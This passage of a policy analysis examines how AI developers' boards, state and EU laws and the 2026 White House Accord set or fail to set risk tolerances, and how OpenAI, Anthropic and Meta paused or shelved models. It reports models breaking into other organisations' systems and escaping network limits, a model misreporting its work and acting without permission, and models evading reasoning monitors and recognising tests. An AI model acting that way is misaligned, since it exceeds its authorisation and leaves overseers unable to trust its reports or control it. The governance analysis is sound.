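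State AI laws may change this. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law, so directors who knowingly let that happen would be more exposed to liability. Unfortunately, this gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a shareholder could prove that a company exceeded a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 but would find it almost impossible to prove that it exceeded "acceptable levels" of risk.

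These lawsuits would do little for the public in any case, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

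1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

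A committee with those duties would provide much of what the court found missing at Blue Bell. It might also increase the directors' legal exposure, because directors who receive an alarming report and do nothing have knowingly ignored a warning.

The accord doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Suppose a company designs a filter to block 90% of dangerous requests. If the internal team and the outside auditor both confirm that it does, the board committee has nothing to fix. The company has kept its promise whether the remaining risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 50.

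One clause of the accord requires companies to prevent their models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". That amounts to zero tolerance, since a single incident would break the rule. Mascellino notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Perhaps the signatories meant the clause as a goal. If they meant it literally, the accord would need to specify a consequence for the next breach, such as a halt in testing, but it includes none.

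The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks its work and how. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted in the text that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. Trump told reporters that the companies understood "they have to self-police".

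### Binding rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a risk tolerance. A company that signs it must define criteria for deciding whether each serious risk is acceptable, justify them, and apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for errors in the tests, safeguards that work less well than expected, and abilities that users may draw out later. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company cannot simply proceed.

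The Code calls for measurable tiers, normally based on what a model can do, and allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. The criteria don't have to include a probability, so OpenAI can publish a Frontier Governance Framework under the Code without a numerical limit. OpenAI assigns responsibility for compliance to its Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Those directors could presumably keep a model off the European market, but they seem less able to stop a training run in the United States.

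The AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate these risks even if, like Meta, they refused to sign the voluntary Code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, impose fines, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can therefore challenge the level of risk a company has chosen by arguing that the company hasn't done enough to reduce the risk. The Commission has no official figure to compare that level with, so a dispute would probably depend on whether the company's justification was reasonable.

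California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains its thresholds and safeguards, follow it, and report serious incidents. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes misleading statements about its risks, for up to $1 million per violation. But the act doesn't let the attorney general sue a company for setting its risk tolerance too high.

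The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's law. It would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide that a company's tolerance was too high. The governor negotiated a final law much closer to California's, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois appears to have taken the same general approach, with more emphasis on outside audits.

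| Rule | What it requires about tolerance | Can a regulator challenge the level? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories define and justify acceptance criteria and apply them with a safety margin | Yes, though no official level exists |
| California | The developer publishes its own thresholds and follows its framework | No, only a failure to follow the framework or a misleading statement |
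| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Apparently not, since the ban on "unreasonable risk" was dropped |
| Illinois | Similar disclosure, with outside checks | Apparently not |
| White House Accord | Nothing | No regulator enforces it |

A compliance audit doesn't fill the gap in the American laws. If a company's framework allows release at a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and the company releases a model at that risk, a diligent auditor will report that the company followed its framework.

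### When a board did overrule management

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody seriously disputed its power to do so. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

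The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of safety losing to money, as it is often described. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The staff had several motives. Many were loyal to Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares that the crisis had put in doubt.

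The episode does show that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere. Delaying one model is a much smaller demand than dismissing a popular chief executive, so a board that tried it might well succeed. The staff could also support the board next time, which would make it easier for a cautious board to act. Mills's sources inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 included many people who thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous.

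### Shareholders

A stock-market listing would bring in investors who may care a great deal about a missed launch. Anthropic has filed a prospectus, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* described OpenAI's listing as delayed in September 2026. When a company's share price falls 10% on news of a delay, executives and staff paid in shares lose money that day, but nobody sees any accident the delay prevented.

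OpenAI and Anthropic have some protection against commercial pressure. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits on questions of safety. Anthropic's directors, like those of any Delaware public benefit corporation, have to balance profits against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. But OpenAI's stricter rule applies only if someone decides that a question is about safety. If managers present a launch date as a commercial matter, the directors may never apply the rule.

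Listing on a stock exchange also has an advantage, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks. This gives executives a personal reason to be accurate in public. Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a prospectus. Accurate disclosure helps a board enforce its risk tolerance only indirectly, because a company can disclose a terrible risk and still take it.

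### Where the directors get their numbers

A director with full power and good intentions still depends on the information managers provide. Suppose the imagined company's analysts use different assumptions to produce three estimates of a model's risk: 1 in 30,000, 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 300,000. The board's limit is 1 in 100,000. If management finds the assumptions behind the lowest estimate most convincing and sends only that one, the directors will see a risk one-third of their limit. Nobody will have lied to them, but they won't know that the other two estimates were over the limit.

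Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Her account is one side of a bitter dispute, but the committee's new powers don't solve the problem she describes. Kolter has the right to attend company board meetings and receive the same information as its directors, but this helps little if the directors are poorly informed.

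A board also relies on the staff who produce the risk estimates. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, management can reorganise these staff.

US banking regulators address a similar problem by requiring the chief risk officer at the largest banks to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The officer can then take bad news to the board without going through management. An AI developer's board could easily copy this. It could insist on seeing every estimate the analysts made, and require its own consent before anyone dismissed the head of the risk team.

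The outside evaluators promised in the accord could help more. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is far more access than most outside testers have had. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. To serve the board, an evaluator should be able to send its findings to the committee before management edits them, and the committee should decide whether to renew the evaluator's contract.

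The committee would also need a tolerance to compare the findings with. An evaluator might report that OpenAI's monitors catch 95% of a model's sabotage attempts. Without a standard set beforehand, the directors would have to ask management whether 95% is good enough.

### Who has the right to choose the level?

Many people think that no board should choose the acceptable level of risk. The public bears most of the risk from a frontier model and never appointed OpenAI's directors, so on this view only a government can legitimately decide how much is acceptable. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both lean this way. In June 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, responded to an earlier voluntary framework from Trump by saying that government must be able "to block the release" of systems with an unacceptable national security risk, according to CGTN (2026),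 a Chinese state broadcaster.

OpenAI accepts part of the argument. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company has written that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as on keeping human control. It would be odd to apply that principle to self-improvement but not to a model that could help kill thousands of people.

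One reply is that governments may choose badly. CBS News reports that Trump has called worries about AI endangering humanity a "hoax", and a government in a race with China might accept more risk than a cautious company would. Governments also know less than developers about unreleased models. And an American government can consent to risk only for Americans, although an engineered virus would spread to other countries. These are real problems, but a company's directors answer to even fewer of the people at risk.

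A better reply is that a board needs no democratic mandate to be more careful than the law requires. If it decides never to add more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an attack, the public still has the right to demand a limit of 1 in a million. The objection applies to the risk that the board accepts, which falls on people who had no say in it.

Boards have a reason to publish their risk tolerances, because a legislature that read "1 in 100,000 a year" could decide the figure was too high and pass a stricter one. It can't easily do that with a promise to keep risk at acceptable levels, because the company hasn't said how much risk it is asking the public to accept.

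## What developers do when a model falls short of the standard

Developers don't publish how much risk they accept, so when one holds a model back, outsiders can see what the company does but can't say exactly what limit the model exceeded. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta restricted, postponed or shelved models, and OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some training.

None of the developers was aiming for zero risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make the risks from AI very small.

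Most of the decisions followed a series of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what people had asked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, each of which said that a model had got into at least one other organisation's systems during testing. If these companies had promised to halt work after any such incident, all four would have had to do so.

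### Limiting who can use a model, and for what

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic avoided the risk of a general release, reduced the remaining risk by choosing the users, and accepted what was left. It also gave up the business it could have done with everyone else. If Anthropic had refused to increase the chance of a major cyberattack at all, it would have had to turn away the selected users too, including Mozilla, which was using the model to help repair Firefox.

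In August, OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some training and testing met the new standard, while many other Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers upgraded the systems running them. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began the release. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

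Withholding a function from a language model is less secure than leaving a part out of a car. The public version of Astra presumably still has most of the knowledge that makes it dangerous, and it relies on refusals and filters to keep that knowledge from users. OpenAI had trouble with refusals in the next model it released at the same level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted the models' refusals after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Thezvi says this only partly fixed the problem.

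A board that accepted no probability of catastrophe would have stopped work on Astra in August. Under a no-breach policy, OpenAI could release the model once it had the required safeguards. But OpenAI was still rewriting its framework that month, so it was deciding what a Critical model needed while preparing to release one. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI wrote the rules to fit Astra. Anthropic had revised its own rules in February, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

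### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

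Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced the decision on 28 September. Under the company's framework, its leadership makes such decisions and a board committee oversees them. CBS News quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than its predecessors, so the persistence that made it more useful may also have contributed to the problem.

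OpenAI gave up the October launch of its best model but still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a less capable one. It had a successor to the unreleased model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November. The decision therefore delayed its top model by perhaps a month or two, which is a real loss in this industry but a small one compared with abandoning the work.

The two faults were not catastrophes in themselves, so a zero-tolerance policy that covered only mass deaths might not have applied to them. However, a model that ignores limits on its authority is more worrying when it can also break into well-defended systems. A no-breach policy would have required OpenAI to shelve the model if the company had written down a minimum score beforehand. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave no figure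 for the bar.

The lack of a published minimum matters more because of the model that came next, GPT-6.2 Astra. In material quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It may be much milder, and OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-6.2 Astra, but without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell whether the model met the standard or OpenAI lowered it. thezvi thinks a similar score is itself bad news, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

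### Pausing or postponing training

In August, OpenAI responded to the breach of Hugging Face by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says training is included because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI also stopped its research computers from running frontier models on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then let some of this work resume after checking it case by case.

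OpenAI's published accounts of its safeguards mostly describe demands on staff time and computing power. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the monitoring cost directly to customers.

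Despite the August measures, there was another incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round its network restrictions and reached the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI acted much as it would have under a no-occurrence policy for warning events. It halted when something went wrong and restarted after making repairs. But it had not committed itself to halting, and it alone decided when the repairs were good enough. After the second event, a board with a written rule could at least have asked why the safeguards added after the first had failed.

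Anthropic also paused work during the summer, after checking 141,000 test runs and finding that its models had got into three organisations' systems. By the end of August, it had halted cyber evaluations by outside firms and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

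On 30 November he announced two further steps, and the reasons for them differ:

- Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted this, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety before it began.
- Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says that it had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough.

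Models fell short only in the second case. In the first, there was no model yet, and Anthropic judged that the company itself wasn't ready. It used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to set up restricted computing clusters that would make a model's weights harder to steal. Amodei called the delays costly. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

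Amodei doesn't support an indefinite pause, which he thinks would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of zero tolerance, but it has no test for when it applies. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice if safe development were impossible, or why it would then stop.

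Meta's case is the hardest to assess. In August the company disclosed that a Muse model had got into another company's systems, and blamed a mistake in how an outside firm had set up a test. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the wider industry didn't need to slow down. He didn't identify the fault, the standard or the person who made the decision, or say how much the delay cost. A board that tolerated no such incidents would have halted in August, but outsiders can't tell whether the incident contributed to the delay.

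### What each response leaves

The same few responses recur across these companies.

| Response | Treatment | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the access | Avoids general release and reduces the rest | Misuse by the selected users, or by someone who steals an account |
| Withhold a function | Reduces | Users who get past the refusals |
| Release a weaker model | Avoids releasing the stronger one | The weaker model's own risks, and whatever the company does with the stronger one |
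| Keep the model internal | Avoids release | Theft, misuse by staff, and harmful actions by the model |
| Delay | Avoids for a time | The same risk later, unless the company uses the time well |
| Revise the threshold | Accepts a different level of risk | Whatever the new wording permits |
| Seek limits common to all developers | Avoids some future models | Developers that don't join or don't comply |

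None of these options shares the risk with another party, and all of them leave some of it for the company to accept. Delay is the most flexible, because a company can use it before training as well as before release. It is also the easiest to announce without changing anything. A delay only postpones the risk unless engineers use the time to fix known weaknesses.

A company that restricts or shelves a finished model still has it on its own computers. This is one reason OpenAI has started to require evidence of safety well before launch.

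### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

On 28 September, the day it announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement to have this before continuing a run is important because training can produce a much more capable model than the one staff assessed at the start. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for technical safeguards, the way staff run the training, and incident investigations.

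The November policy applies different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model with several layers of isolation and no live internet connection. During internal use, staff can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. Containment then provides much less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, technical blocks and live monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also has to deal with misuse by very large numbers of people. OpenAI admits that the extra evidence slows its releases.

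A planned outside assessment shows what the argument in such a safety case could look like. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will assess four claims about models that might work against OpenAI:

1. Training did not reward the models for subverting their developer.
2. Demanding tests do not get them to do so.
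3. They have not tried it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has made five attempts, and the monitors have an independent 50% chance of missing each one. The chance that they miss all five is about 3%, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence. If the monitors have a 90% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that they miss all five rises to 59%, and a clean record would be weak evidence.

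OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra make the second and fourth claims harder to support. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi expects those monitors to lose most of their value in the cases that matter, though he thinks that for now they could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

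Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, describes a study of models that often reasoned about how people were overseeing them. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI accepts that it can't test a model in every situation, and combines fixed tests with observation of real use and attempts by AI agents to provoke misbehaviour.

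A safety case also has to show that people can step in quickly enough. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. By November, it had a "control room" that could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August targets still apply, an agent could work for about an hour before anyone had to give that order, which is quite a long time for software that can try thousands of passwords.

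Requiring this evidence before training continues is clearly better than checking just before launch, because it can prevent some harms inside the company. The requirement doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be, and OpenAI still judges its own safety cases. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman has suggested that developers agree on how to evaluate safety cases and search them for weaknesses by the time they are first used.

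### Does a strict release rule move the risk inside the company?

Critics of strict release rules say a developer that can't release its best model will use it internally instead, where fewer people can see what it does. Mills reports that people inside OpenAI, Anthropic and the wider research community have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. Some of them think companies could sell products built on such a model's output, for example in science or mathematics, without giving customers the model.

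But keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic's spokesperson said, and the company accepts responsibility for its models from training onward.

The incidents support that statement. A model with no customers was involved in the breach of Hugging Face, and the September incident happened during training. Staff may also give an internal model wider permissions than a customer would get, so that it can do real work on the company's systems.

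Suppose, for illustration, that general release of a model would add 10 in a million to the annual chance of a catastrophe: 8 from misuse by customers, 1 from theft of the weights, and 1 from the model's own actions. The company keeps the model internal instead, which removes the risk of misuse by customers and leaves the risk of theft unchanged. But staff let the model run much of the company's research with few restrictions, which raises the risk from its own actions to 4. The total is 5 in a million, half of what it would have been with general release, but a board that applied its risk tolerance only to releases would record it as zero.

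So withholding a model can still be the right decision. It protects best against misuse by outsiders and much less against a model that acts on its own. If wide internal permissions had raised the last figure to 12 instead of 4, keeping the model internal would have been more dangerous than releasing it.

It is harder to show that release rules cause the risk to move inside the company. Developers use almost every model internally before they release it, so the internal risk would exist even without a release rule. A strict rule could lengthen the period of internal use. It could also change what staff use the model for, because a company that can't earn money from customers has more reason to use the model to help build the next one. That use may need the most restraint, since it could produce stronger models faster than people can check them.

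To address this incentive, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to develop more powerful ones. Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days. Two weeks is enough time to run a set of tests, but probably not to fix any serious fault they find.

Company rules don't yet cover internal use as fully as release. The risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round its oversight. The company's newer safety cases cover more internal use. Amodei proposes a law requiring an assessment of alignment, monitoring and security before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, with regulators able to block either step. A company's board could adopt the same assessment rule today. Companies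 can address risk that shifts to internal use by applying their risk tolerance there too, without loosening the standard for release.

### Limits common to all developers

A common limit is meant to keep cautious developers from losing ground to rivals. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that every developer would promise not to cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants an industry standard to specify a first limit and the milestones a developer must reach before passing it. One milestone he suggests is an alternative to monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

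Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity. To calculate it, researchers have a model read a text and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. They average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign to get a number called the loss. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, then:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, as a geometric average. Lower perplexity and lower loss both mean better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or average probabilities of roughly 37% and 40%. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they would be. He presented that range as an extrapolation, not as a proposal for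 the limit.

A limit on loss would have to be precise. GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-3.5, yet their losses differ by only 0.08, so a limit that was wrong by that much could let through another generation of models. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, partly because laboratories' scores are hard to compare.

Altman and Brockman took the proposal further at the end of November. According to InfoCom, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. A limit on abilities would therefore apply even to a model that had passed all its safety tests. The limit could rise as safety methods improved, and they think society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

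This is a capability threshold with a halt, so, like the companies' own thresholds, it leaves somebody to decide how much evidence is enough to go past it. Its advantage is that no company would fall behind by obeying if the others obeyed too. But a developer that secretly crossed the limit could take the lead while its rivals waited, and every developer would know this when deciding whether to comply.

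No such agreement exists yet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki named no first limit and no starting date. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. Amodei proposes to address this through legislation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on 23 November to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Business Standard. Even if they met that deadline, the framework would arrive in late 2027. Pachocki expects AI could be helping to drive basic advances in training methods by then.

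### Who supplies the evidence

Almost everything known about why these models fell short comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Companies don't always find or disclose problems promptly. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. After an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute them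 to the company.

Outside assessors could help, and Altman had promised them "employee-like access". But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, and none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

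OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees have told it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Better access still wouldn't show whether the decisions were right. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, because OpenAI didn't release it. Nobody can count the models that companies released without comment despite similar faults, either, since a company has much more reason to announce a cautious decision than a careless one.

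The companies' motives are also hard to separate. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, when caution could cost it sales but also reassure customers and regulators. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing security failures it would have had to fix anyway. An expensive pause is better evidence of commitment than a promise, but neither company has published enough about its finances or schedules for outsiders to work out how much revenue it gave up.
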